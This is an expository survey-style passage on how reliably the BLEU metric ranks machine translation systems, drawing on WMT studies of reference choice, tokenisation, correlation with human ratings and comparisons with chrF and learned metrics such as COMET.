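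All the test sentences also came from the European Parliament. The statistical systems had learned the usual wording of its translators, while Systran had not. Learning this wording probably raised the statistical systems' BLEU scores more than it improved their translations.

### How the reference changes the score

The same translations can get very different BLEU scores from two correct references. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested this with WMT's 2019 English-to-German systems. They asked linguists to rewrite the official reference as much as possible without changing its meaning, using synonyms and different sentence structures. These are the results for the seven best systems, with the human scores from WMT's evaluation:

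| System | Human score | BLEU, official reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.347 | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| Microsoft-sd | 0.311 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| Microsoft-dl | 0.296 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| MSRA | 0.214 | 46.0 | 14.2 |
| UCAM | 0.213 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| NEU | 0.208 | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| MLLP | 0.189 | 42.4 | 13.3 |

Facebook's score fell from 43.6 to 15.1 when a different reference was used, although its translations had not changed. A BLEU score therefore means little unless one knows which reference was used. Unlike a DA rating, a BLEU score of 44 is not a mark out of 100.

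The paraphrased reference also changed how BLEU ranked the systems. With the official reference, BLEU ranked the system that people rated highest sixth out of seven, and it reversed the human order for 8 of the 21 pairs. With the paraphrased reference, it reversed none, though two pairs were tied. Some of this improvement may be luck, since the human scores of MSRA, UCAM and NEU are almost identical. Over all 22 systems, the improvement was smaller, with Kendall's τ between BLEU and the human ranking rising from 0.72 to 0.79.

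Freitag and colleagues attribute the difference to translationese. Human translators often follow the structure of the source sentence, and BLEU then gives higher scores to systems that do the same. They looked at which four-word runs in Facebook's output matched each reference most often. With the official reference, the most common match was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrase, the most common matches had more content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake", but each occurred only three times.

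They then tested three versions of a system that differed in how natural their German was. The basic version had learned only from human translations. The second had a program that rewrote its output to sound more natural. The third had also learned from ordinary German text that a machine had translated into English.

| Version | Human adequacy rating | BLEU, official reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
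|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| Rewritten output | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| Extra German text | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the official reference, BLEU ranked the worst version, the basic one, first. With the paraphrased reference, it ranked the versions correctly, but by only 0.2 points each time. This is better evidence that the official reference biased BLEU towards the basic version than that BLEU can measure small improvements with paraphrased references.

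A better translation does not necessarily make a better reference. Raters using DA's scale gave the official reference 85.3 for adequacy and the paraphrase 81.8, yet BLEU agreed better with human judgments when it used the paraphrase as the reference. Freitag and colleagues suspect that flaws in the ratings partly explain this, because raters can more easily check a sentence that follows the source closely.

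References can also contain mistakes, and BLEU rewards translations that repeat them. Kim and colleagues replaced names in references with other names and found that this could reverse the ranking of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems. They tested eight metrics other than BLEU, but BLEU cannot detect a wrong name in a reference because it does not use the source text.

### More than one reference

Papineni and colleagues intended several references to cover the different ways of translating a sentence. An n-gram then counts as a match if it appears in any of them. Suppose the committee sentence has a second reference, "on Monday the committee refused to pass the new spending plan". System 2's correct translation now scores 40.6 instead of 0, but System 1's mistranslation still scores 66.9.

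Adding references raises most BLEU scores, whether or not it improves the ranking. In Freitag and colleagues' study, BLEU with two ordinary references had a τ of 0.75 with the human ranking, compared with 0.72 and 0.76 when each reference was used alone. Two translators who follow the source sentence will often choose similar wording, so the second adds little variety. Adding paraphrases to the ordinary references did not help either, because most of the n-grams that matched a paraphrase already matched an ordinary reference.

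A different way of using paraphrases has worked better for sign language translation. *Beyond a Single Reference* (2026) describes a version of BLEU that scores a translation against each of several paraphrases separately and keeps the highest score. This version agreed with human judgments more closely than ordinary BLEU did, especially for translations with unusually low or high scores. Sign language systems are much weaker than text systems, so the improvement may not carry over to comparisons between text systems of similar quality at WMT.

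### Tokenisation and sacreBLEU

Before BLEU is computed, a program splits the text into words. This step, *tokenisation*, usually separates punctuation from the words next to it, so that "Monday." becomes "Monday" and a full stop. Programs differ in details such as whether they treat "rich-text" as one word or two. Each of these choices changes the n-grams and therefore the score, and for years researchers chose their own tokenisation and often did not report it.

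Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, computed BLEU in several common ways for one system's WMT 2017 translations. For German to English, the scores ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. Across the 12 translation directions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged about one point, which is larger than the improvements many papers claimed.

Other choices had larger effects:

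| Choice | Translation direction | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep capital letters, or ignore them | German to English | 33.0 or 34.2 |
| Keep rare words, or replace them all with one marker | English to Finnish | 22.2 or 25.4 |
| Use one reference, or two | English to Finnish | 22.04 or 25.25 |

Replacing rare words raises the score because two different rare words then count as a match. Post describes this as an easy mistake, since some systems of the time processed their own text the same way. Even the test set could be unclear. WMT's 2014 English-to-German set has two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not specify which they used.

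Post tried to find out how seven influential papers had calculated their BLEU scores, but could not fully determine the method for four of them. Readers who compared these papers' scores could not know how much of the difference came from the translations.

Post's solution was a free program called *sacreBLEU*. The researcher gives it ordinary text, and it downloads the references and applies WMT's tokenisation to both. It also prints a short line that the researcher can copy into the paper, recording the settings, including the number of references, the treatment of capitals and the type of smoothing. *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls sacreBLEU the gold standard for published scores.

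The program's scores are comparable only when researchers use the same test set and settings, and its default settings do not suit every kind of text. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "HAMBURG1*". One translation scores 25.61 with the default tokenisation but 10.18 with tokenisation turned off. The default splits off the asterisks and counts them as words, so the translation gets credit for asterisks that also appear in the reference.

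### Low scores for good translations of Galen

When BLEU was new, a correct translation worded quite differently from the reference was more likely to come from a person than from a machine. Current language models also produce such translations. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate 20 passages by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. Half came from a theoretical work with two published English translations. The other half came from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English, so a member of the team wrote a reference.

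Specialists compared all 60 translations with the Greek, using a version of MQM that added critical errors, worth 25 penalty points each. A translation's score was 100 minus its penalty points per 100 words. Three translations from the drug book did very well with the specialists and badly with BLEU:

| Translation | Specialists' score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 6, ChatGPT | 95.7 | 9.1 |
| Passage 6, Claude | 97.9 | 13.8 |
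| Passage 7, ChatGPT | 97.8 | 17.6 |

ChatGPT's version of passage 6 scored well above the average for translations of the drug book with the specialists (95.7 against 79.9) but well below the average in BLEU (9.1 against 17.1). BLEU's error is in this relative position. The gap between 95.7 and 9.1 is not in itself evidence of an error, because the two scales are not comparable.

BLEU also exaggerated the difference between the two books. These averages leave out two passages full of rare drug names that all three models translated badly. On the remaining passages, the specialists' average score was 95.2 for the theoretical work and 91.4 for the drug book, while the average BLEU score was 47% lower for the drug book.

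Part of this drop comes from having one reference instead of two. Zainaldin and colleagues suggest the drop may also have occurred because the models saw the published translations of the theoretical work in training and picked up some of their wording. If so, remembering a reference raised the models' BLEU scores for that work.

Within the theoretical work, where nearly all the translations were good, BLEU barely correlated with the specialists' scores (−0.08). The other six metrics in the study did no better there. With only 30 translations of similar quality, even a fairly good metric might show no clear correlation.

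### Whole test sets

The main defence of BLEU against these examples is that its designers meant it for whole test sets, and most of the examples are single sentences or passages. BLEU adds up the matches over all segments before calculating the precisions, so one sentence without a four-word match does not reduce the score to zero. If a single system had produced both of the committee translations, its four precisions would be 15/20, 10/18, 6/16 and 3/14, and its score would be 42.8. Scored separately, one translation gets 66.9 and the other 0. Post notes that a zero count is rare over a whole test set.

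Errors can also even out over a large test set. Each system will sometimes choose the same synonym as the reference and sometimes a different one. If every system loses about the same number of points for correct wording that differs from the reference, the ranking is unaffected. In the 2005 evaluation, BLEU closely followed the adequacy scores of the six similar systems, which supports this defence of BLEU.

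When one system consistently words things differently from the reference, as Systran did, the points it loses do not average out across sentences. Testing on more sentences then makes the wrong result look more certain, just as collecting more ratings does when crowd workers share a bias. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore recommended BLEU for tracking broad changes to one system and for comparing systems of the same type, but not for comparing very different types.

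They also advised against using BLEU to track improvements that affect few sentences. Suppose a test set has 3,000 sentences averaging 25 words, and a system drops "not" from 30 of them. If its BLEU score would otherwise be about 40, the omissions lower it by at most about 0.15 points, whereas a change of tokenisation can lower it by much more.

Average DA ratings are not much better at detecting such rare errors. If every worker noticed the missing word and gave those 30 sentences 70 points less, the system's average rating would fall by only 0.7 out of 100, which is too little to detect with the usual 1,500 ratings. The test sets make the problem slightly worse because only 9.6% to 20% of their sentences contain negation, according to Hossain and colleagues, compared with 27% to 30% in transcripts of conversation.

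Developers who rely on BLEU may also abandon good ideas. Researchers had judged some attempts to use grammar or to identify the intended sense of a word unsuccessful because BLEU did not rise, and in 2006 Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested revisiting them. Freitag and colleagues raised the same concern in 2020 about methods that make translations more natural.

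## How far BLEU agrees with human ratings of systems

Single examples of BLEU going wrong do not show how often it does, so researchers calculate BLEU scores for systems that people have already rated and check how closely the two sets of scores agree. WMT has run such a comparison every year since 2007, and from 2017 its official human scores came from DA. Published figures for BLEU's agreement with human ratings range from almost perfect to worse than chance, partly because researchers measure agreement in different ways and on different sets of systems.

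### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

The usual measure is *Pearson's correlation*, $r$. If system $i$ has the human score $H_i$ and the metric score $M_i$, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (H_i - \bar{H})(M_i - \bar{M})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (H_i - \bar{H})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar{M})^2}}$$

where $\bar{H}$ and $\bar{M}$ are the averages over all systems. The correlation is 1 if the systems lie on a rising straight line when one score is plotted against the other, and −1 if they lie on a falling one. In 2018, WMT's *metrics task* compared metrics by the absolute value of $r$, because some metrics count errors and should fall as quality rises.

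Until 2013 WMT used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the systems. Many systems have nearly equal human scores, and Spearman's correlation heavily penalises a metric that orders them differently. Pearson's correlation changes little with such swaps, but it depends too much on systems whose scores are far from the rest.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do. Guessing would give 50%. If there are no ties, an accuracy of $a$ corresponds to a Kendall's τ of $2a - 1$.

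Five invented systems show how far these measures can diverge:

| System | Human score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 33 |
| B | 71 | 32 |
| C | 72 | 31 |
| D | 73 | 30 |
| E | 40 | 15 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.97, but this high value depends on system E. Without E, the correlation is −1, and BLEU ranks the four good systems in exactly the wrong order. E is so far below average on both scales that it alone supplies 81% of the sum in the numerator. Pairwise accuracy is 4 out of 10, because BLEU correctly puts E below each of the others but gets the remaining six pairs wrong. A developer who used BLEU to choose between A and D would be badly misled, and could not tell this from the correlation of 0.97.

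One bad system can have a similar effect in real data. *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment* (Graham and Baldwin, 2014) compared two metrics on WMT's 2012 Spanish-to-English systems. Both had a Spearman correlation of 0.965 with the human scores, but their Pearson correlations were 0.881 and 0.971. Most of the Pearson difference came from how the two metrics scored the worst system.

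### Testing whether another metric beats BLEU

Researchers who propose a new metric usually report that it correlates better with human scores than BLEU does. Both correlations come from the same dozen or so systems, so the difference could be due to chance. Graham and Baldwin recommended checking this with the *Williams test*. Let $r_1$ be the new metric's correlation with the human scores, $r_2$ BLEU's correlation with them, $r_{12}$ the correlation between the two metrics, and $n$ the number of systems. The test statistic is

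$$t = \frac{(r_1 - r_2)\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}}{\sqrt{2K\,\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \frac{(r_1+r_2)^2}{4}\,(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

with

$$K = 1 - r_{12}^2 - r_1^2 - r_2^2 + 2\,r_{12}\,r_1\,r_2$$

A large $t$, judged against the t-distribution with $n - 3$ degrees of freedom, means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The test takes $r_{12}$ into account because chance affects two similar metrics in mostly the same way. An odd system that lowers one correlation will probably lower the other too, so a difference that remains is stronger evidence. Suppose there are 12 systems, and the new metric correlates with human ratings at 0.95 and BLEU at 0.88. If the two metrics correlate with each other at 0.95, $t$ is 2.18 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. If they correlate at only 0.85, $t$ is 1.33 and p is about 0.11, so the same improvement is no longer significant.

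Graham and Baldwin applied the test to the metrics in WMT's 2012 task. Only 34% of the comparisons with BLEU showed a significant improvement, and no metric significantly beat BLEU for every language pair. Each language pair had so few systems that the test could have missed real differences, so the results are better evidence that earlier claims of improvement over BLEU were premature than that BLEU was as good as the other metrics.

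### Correlations with DA from 2017 to 2020

In 2017, WMT compared metrics with DA scores from researchers and from Mechanical Turk workers who had passed the reliability test. Bojar, Graham and Kamran (2017), in *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task*, give these correlations for BLEU:

| Other language | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.971 | 0.956 |
| German | 0.923 | 0.804 |
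| Finnish | 0.903 | 0.920 |
| Latvian | 0.979 | 0.866 |
| Russian | 0.912 | 0.898 |
| Turkish | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| Chinese | 0.864 | 0.981 |

Ten of these 14 figures are above 0.9. However, chrF, which counts shared runs of characters instead of words, did better than BLEU for nine of the 14. It can give partial credit for a different form of the right word, which matters in languages with many word endings. For English to Latvian, chrF reached 0.955 and BLEU 0.866.

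Bojar and colleagues warned that the result depends on which systems are compared, because systems that differ widely in quality are easier to rank. The Czech-to-English figure of 0.971 comes from only four systems.

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, averaged BLEU's correlations over all language pairs in each year's task, giving more weight to pairs with more systems:

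| Year | Systems | BLEU's average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 152 | 0.910 |
| 2018 | 149 | 0.955 |
| 2019 | 225 | 0.906 |
| 2020 | 184 | 0.837 |
| 2020, without outlying systems | 168 | 0.740 |

They also found no year in which BLEU's average was higher than chrF's. In 2020, leaving out just 16 of the 184 systems lowered the average by almost 0.1.

### Removing outlying systems

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, studied this effect in WMT's 2019 data, with DA scores as the human standard. They needed a rule for deciding which systems were outliers. Removing any system too many standard deviations from the mean can miss an outlier, because the outlier itself shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. System E in the invented example is 25 points below the mean but only 1.8 standard deviations away.

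They used medians instead, because one extreme value barely moves a median:

$$z_i = \frac{H_i - \mathrm{median}(H)}{1.483 \times \mathrm{median}\big(|H_i - \mathrm{median}(H)|\big)}$$

A system is an outlier if $z_i$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example, the median human score is 71 and the median distance from it is 1, so system E gets −31/1.483, or about −21, while system D gets 1.3. The rule uses only the human scores because when a metric gives a very low score to a system that people rate normally, the metric is wrong, and removing the system would hide that error.

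Twelve of the 18 language pairs had outliers. BLEU's correlation fell in ten of them when Mathur and colleagues removed the outliers, though often only slightly. These are some of the results, with BLEU calculated by sacreBLEU:

| Translation direction | Systems removed | BLEU, all systems | BLEU, without outliers | chrF, all systems | chrF, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2 of 22 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
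| English to Kazakh | 2 of 11 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| German to Czech | 1 of 11 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Chinese to English | 2 of 15 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Lithuanian to English | 1 of 11 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gujarati to English | 1 of 11 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

For English to German, the outliers had made BLEU and chrF look equally good. The most extreme case was YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source instead of a reference. Its English-to-German correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01 without the outliers, so it only separated the very bad systems from the others.

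For Gujarati, by contrast, removing the outlier raised the correlation because most metrics had scored that system too high. Removing it hid this error, so evaluations should report the correlation both with and without outliers.

The correlation with human ratings also depended on which program calculated BLEU. WMT used both sacreBLEU and an older program. With the older program, the English-to-German correlation fell from 0.921 to 0.419 without the outliers. SacreBLEU had the higher correlation for English to Czech (0.994, compared with 0.897 for the older program), but the lower one for English to Chinese (0.801, compared with 0.901).

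### How often people confirm a BLEU gain

Researchers comparing a new system with an old one want to know whether a gain of, say, 1.5 BLEU points means better translations, which correlations don't show. Mathur and colleagues therefore took all 1,362 pairs of WMT 2019 systems that shared a language pair and tested whether the DA scores of each pair differed significantly and whether the BLEU scores did.

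The significance test for BLEU was a bootstrap test, which recalculates both systems' scores on many random samples of sentences drawn, with repeats, from the test set. The difference is significant if one system scores higher in nearly all the samples.

| Difference in BLEU | What the DA ratings showed |
|---|---|
| Not significant | One system significantly better in about half of the pairs |
| Significant, up to 3 points | No significant difference in more than half of the pairs |
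| Significant, 3 to 5 points | No significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs |

Mathur and colleagues say that most published gains are between one and two BLEU points, and that people confirmed improvements of that size only about half the time. The pattern was the same among neural systems submitted by researchers, so older kinds of systems did not explain it. The other metrics had similar problems, though chrF and two metrics based on language models made fewer errors. More than half of each metric's errors were common to all five metrics.

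Some of the unconfirmed BLEU gains were probably real improvements too small for DA to detect with the usual number of ratings. The top row of the table is stronger evidence against BLEU, because it covers cases where human ratings differed significantly but BLEU scores did not.

### Noise in the human scores

Even a perfect metric would not agree perfectly with DA, because DA scores contain random error. Suppose that a metric measures the true quality of every system exactly. If the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each DA score has a standard error of SE, the metric's correlation with DA will be about

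$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}}$$

In the crowd's re-evaluation of the 2012 Spanish-to-English systems, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.19 and a standard error of about 0.028, so a perfect metric would have correlated with them at 0.99. This fits what Graham, Awad and Smeaton (2017) observed in *Evaluation of Automatic Video Captioning Using Direct Assessment*, that repeated DA evaluations gave almost the same system scores. But if the systems were close competitors whose true scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, a perfect metric would correlate with the crowd's scores at only about 0.73, given the same number of ratings.

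Errors in DA rankings also limit the pairwise accuracy a metric can reach. If one system is truly better by 0.02 and the standard error of the difference is 0.04, DA will put the pair in the wrong order 31% of the time, and a perfect metric's correct ordering will then count as an error.

This noise explains why metrics had seemed unable to judge good translations. In 2019, WMT's organisers noticed that metrics' correlations with DA often fell towards zero or below when they looked at only the four best systems. Mathur and colleagues checked every group of four neighbouring systems in the rankings. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with DA was close to 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth, and about −1 on those ranked first to fourth. The two groups share three systems, so the swing is little evidence about BLEU. Mathur and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the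 quality of the systems and the correlation, and thought that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to settle the question.

Random error usually makes a metric look worse than it is, but an error that the metric shares with the raters can make it look better. In reference-based DA, raters compare translations with the same reference that BLEU uses, so if they favour the reference's wording even slightly, some of their agreement with BLEU will come from that preference. Agreement with DA is also weak evidence for a metric where DA itself is doubtful, as in WMT's 2020 Chinese-to-English evaluation.

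### A larger test at Microsoft

Kocmi and colleagues had far more data than WMT. Between 2018 and 2021, Microsoft collected 2.3 million ratings of sentences translated by 4,380 systems, covering 101 languages. The raters were paid bilingual speakers rather than a crowd, and they rated translations against the source. For each comparison, they rated every system on the same set of about 500 sentences, and each rater scored the same number of translations from each system.

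The researchers measured pairwise accuracy, because some metrics' scores had different ranges in different languages, which makes a correlation across languages misleading. These are the results for four of the 12 metrics:

| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs that people separated at p < 0.05 | 1,176 pairs that people separated at p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
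| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 96.2% |
| TER | 75.6% | 89.2% | 96.2% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 94.6% |

TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, and COMET is a learned metric. BLEU came tenth of the 12 metrics. Its accuracy rose by almost 14 percentage points when Kocmi and colleagues left out pairs of systems that people could not tell apart. Part of that rise comes from removing noise in the ratings, and part from removing pairs close in quality, which are harder for any metric to rank.

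BLEU's accuracy was 88.2%, so it scored the worse system higher in 203 of the 1,717 pairs. COMET did so in about 60. In half of BLEU's errors, the worse system led by more than 1.3 points, so a one-point lead does not reliably show that a system is better. On transcripts of parliamentary discussions, BLEU ordered only 61.5% of 78 pairs correctly. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that metrics based on matching text work poorly when the speech is disjointed and the expected translation is fluent.

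Ignoring BLEU differences that were not significant in a bootstrap test raised the metric's accuracy from 74.6% to 83.4%. But this also missed many real differences, because human raters had found a significant difference in 27.4% of the ignored pairs.

### Did BLEU hold back better systems?

Microsoft's developers used BLEU to decide which new models were worth a human evaluation, so raters never saw a model whose BLEU score fell, even if people would have preferred it. Kocmi and colleagues looked for signs of this selection effect in 333 evaluations that each compared Microsoft's best model from the previous year, its latest model and a competitor's system.

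BLEU agreed with human ratings on which system was better in 90.7% of 246 pairs that compared Microsoft's latest model with the competitor's, while COMET agreed in 98.4%. In 161 pairs that compared two of Microsoft's own models, BLEU agreed in 99.4%, the highest of any metric, and COMET in 98.1%. The developers may have already discarded the models on which BLEU and people disagreed, which would explain BLEU's higher accuracy in the second group.

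There is fairly good evidence that selecting models with BLEU made BLEU look more accurate, but much less evidence that it led developers to reject good models. BLEU agreed with human ratings on only two more pairs than COMET, out of 161, and nearly all the metrics did well on Microsoft's own models, which may have been easy to tell apart. Kocmi and colleagues call their evidence indirect and say that a firm conclusion would require people to rate the rejected models. The same selection probably raised BLEU's accuracy in the full set of 3,344 pairs too, because that set includes improvements that developers had chosen with BLEU's help.

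### Does the agreement hold in new settings?

BLEU is useful only if its agreement with people in past evaluations carries over to the next one. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. It judged them by a standard from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a substitute, such as the amount of virus in the blood, instead of the outcome they care about, such as the patient's health. By that standard, a correlation of at least 0.85 is high and one below 0.70 is low.

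Most correlations for whole machine translation systems were medium or high. Those for individual texts were poor, as were those for programs that generate text without translating it. But the results for translation systems varied widely even when the task hardly changed. WMT tested BLEU on news translation between German and English every year from 2007 to 2016, before it adopted DA:

| Year | German to English | English to German |
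|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The figures up to 2013 are Spearman correlations and the later ones are Pearson correlations, so they are not strictly comparable. Mathur and colleagues think the early correlations were low because the competing systems included strong rule-based ones, which BLEU tends to underrate. By 2016 few such systems remained. If their explanation is right, correlations have been higher since then because WMT's systems became more alike, not because BLEU improved. Reiter concluded that developers can use BLEU to discard bad ideas quickly, but that a paper should not rest its main claim on it. None of the studies in the review checked BLEU against what happens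 to real users of translations.

BLEU agreed poorly with human ratings in a recent test on a very different kind of text. Wang and Di (2026), in *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, had eight language models translate 500 passages of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel, into Japanese. They chose passages full of idioms, customs and religious ideas, and used a published Japanese translation as the reference. The raters were eight graduate students and eight professors, half of them Chinese and half Japanese, and they did not use DA.

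Kendall's τ between BLEU's ranking of the eight models and the human ranking was below 0.1. BLEU therefore ordered at most 15 of the 28 pairs of models correctly, while guessing would average 14. The three other automatic methods had a τ between 0.21 and 0.36, or 17 to 19 correct pairs. Ordering a few more pairs correctly is weak evidence that those methods are better than BLEU, especially since the top three models had almost equal human scores. The results are stronger evidence that none of the four methods can replace human readers for this kind of text.

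The human raters also agreed with each other less than usual. Students rated the published translation's readability at 3.70 on average, lower than that of some of the models, while professors rated it at 4.52. The professors wanted a style that suited an old novel, and the students wanted an easy read. Wang and Di averaged the ratings of both groups, but a metric that agreed perfectly with one group would have disagreed with the other.

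### How much researchers rely on BLEU

These findings matter because most papers have offered no evidence of translation quality except BLEU. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 papers that compared translation systems and were published at the main language-processing conferences from 2010 to 2020. BLEU scores appeared in 98.8% of them, and in 74.3% BLEU was the only measure of quality, human or automatic. The share using only BLEU rose to 82.1% for 2019 and 2020. From 2010 to 2020, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics, but 89% never appeared in another translation paper at those conferences.

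Habit seems to be part of the reason researchers report BLEU. BLEU scores let them compare their work with earlier papers, and some reviewers insisted on them. In 2017, one reviewer was suspicious of a paper because it reported a different metric instead of BLEU.

The comparisons with earlier papers were often unsound. Nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 copied scores from other papers instead of recalculating them, although those scores may have been computed with different tokenisation. The share of papers that tested for statistical significance peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016.

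Many researchers judged a difference by its size instead. Marie and colleagues showed why this is risky by replacing one sentence in the output of a Japanese-to-English system with a single word repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score for the whole test set dropped from 25.5 to 18.7, but a bootstrap test found no significant difference, because about 37% of the random samples leave out the changed sentence and are therefore identical for the two versions.

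A paper that reports only BLEU can rank two systems wrongly even when the difference between their scores is statistically significant. In WMT's 2020 Japanese-to-English evaluation, the NiuTrans system scored 26.6 BLEU and the Tohoku-AIP-NTT system 25.5, a significant difference. However, the Tohoku system was very slightly ahead by chrF, and human raters put it first.

### When to rely on BLEU

BLEU is good at identifying a system that is much worse than the others, which is the main reason it correlates highly with human ratings at WMT. If a change to a system lowers BLEU by ten points, something has probably broken. BLEU can also help developers choose between versions of one system, or between systems of the same type, when the gap is large, the test set and settings are identical, and the difference is significant in a bootstrap test. A gap of more than five points is more reliable than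 one of three, but human raters do not confirm every gap of that size.

A BLEU gain of one or two points, the size most papers report, is a reason to run a human evaluation but can't replace one. An unchanged score is equally inconclusive. BLEU is also unreliable for comparing systems that work in very different ways, comparing machine with human translation, or judging a single text. Scores for literary translation and transcribed speech call for more caution than scores for news.

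Even in the cases that suit BLEU, chrF takes as little computation, needs the same reference translation and has agreed with human ratings slightly more often. The remaining reason to use BLEU is to compare new results with older ones, which works only if the older papers recorded how they calculated their scores.

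## Metrics trained on Direct Assessment ratings, compared with BLEU

WMT's organisers collected DA ratings to rank systems, but the ratings can also be used to train a program to predict how people would rate a new translation. A metric trained on human ratings is called a *learned metric*. In Microsoft's large comparison, the learned metric COMET agreed with human raters clearly more often than BLEU did. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, however, BLEU ranked systems better than several learned metrics, so it now seems less certain that learned metrics will replace BLEU.

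### How a metric learns from ratings

COMET-22, a later version of COMET, uses the source text, the translation and the reference. The language model XLM-RoBERTa turns each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The metric then calculates a single score from the three embeddings. Unlike BLEU, COMET-22 can therefore in principle treat "pass", for example, as closer in meaning to "approve" than "reject" is.

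According to Lavie and colleagues, COMET-22's developers trained it on WMT's DA ratings from 2017 to 2019 and on MLQE-PE, a corpus built for *quality estimation*, which means scoring translations without a reference. In training, the model predicts a score for each translation, and an algorithm adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to the human ratings. Models of this kind usually minimise the mean squared error:

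$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(s_i, t_i, r_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the metric's prediction from source $s_i$, translation $t_i$ and reference $r_i$, and $y_i$ is the human rating. If three workers rate one translation 0, 10 and 95, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 35. Random rating errors therefore tend to cancel out in training, as they do in a system score, but errors that raters share do not. If crowd workers prefer literal translations, a metric trained on their ratings will probably learn the same preference, and testing it against more ratings from similar workers will not reveal the problem.

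CometKiwi is trained on the same ratings as COMET-22 but does not use a reference. MetricX-25, Google's entry in 2025, is built on a larger language model. Its developers trained it on ratings from 2015 to 2023, first on standardised DA ratings and then on a mixture of raw DA ratings and MQM scores. WMT (2026) still offers DA ratings from every year between 2016 and 2022 as training data to anyone building a metric.

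### Soft pairwise accuracy

The organisers of WMT's 2022 metrics task used the title of their report to tell researchers to stop using BLEU. This was still the common view in August 2025, when Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. They ranked the systems automatically by combining three learned metrics with scores from two large language models, and wrote that BLEU had repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgments.

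Lavie and colleagues compared metrics against the human evaluation that followed, in which annotators used ESA or MQM instead of DA. They used *soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA), which gives partial credit according to how certain the ranking of each pair of systems is under the human evaluation and under the metric.

For systems A and B, one significance test on the human scores gives a p-value $p^H$, and another on the metric's scores gives $p^M$. Both tests ask whether A is better, so a p-value near 0 means that A is clearly ahead, one near 1 means that B is clearly ahead, and one near 0.5 means that the test can't separate them. With $N$ systems, SPA is the average agreement over all pairs:

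$$\mathrm{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \Big(1 - \big|p^H_{ij} - p^M_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

Some invented p-values show how it differs from ordinary pairwise accuracy:

| Human p-value | Metric p-value | Contribution to SPA | Contribution to pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (A clearly better) | 0.10 (A probably better) | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.02 (A clearly better) | 0.90 (B probably better) | 0.12 | 0 |
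| 0.45 (about equal) | 0.55 (about equal) | 0.90 | 0 |

In the last row, the metric ranks the systems in the wrong order, but SPA barely penalises it because people could not separate the systems either. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) calls SPA a heuristic because a p-value does not measure the size of a difference. With enough segments, a tiny difference and a large one can both have a p-value near 0.

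### BLEU's result in 2025

These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The last column is for single segments, and gives the share of pairs of translations of the same segment that each metric ordered correctly, with an allowance for ties:

| Metric | SPA | Pairwise accuracy | Accuracy on single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.783 | 0.554 |
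| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.767 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.705 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.539 |
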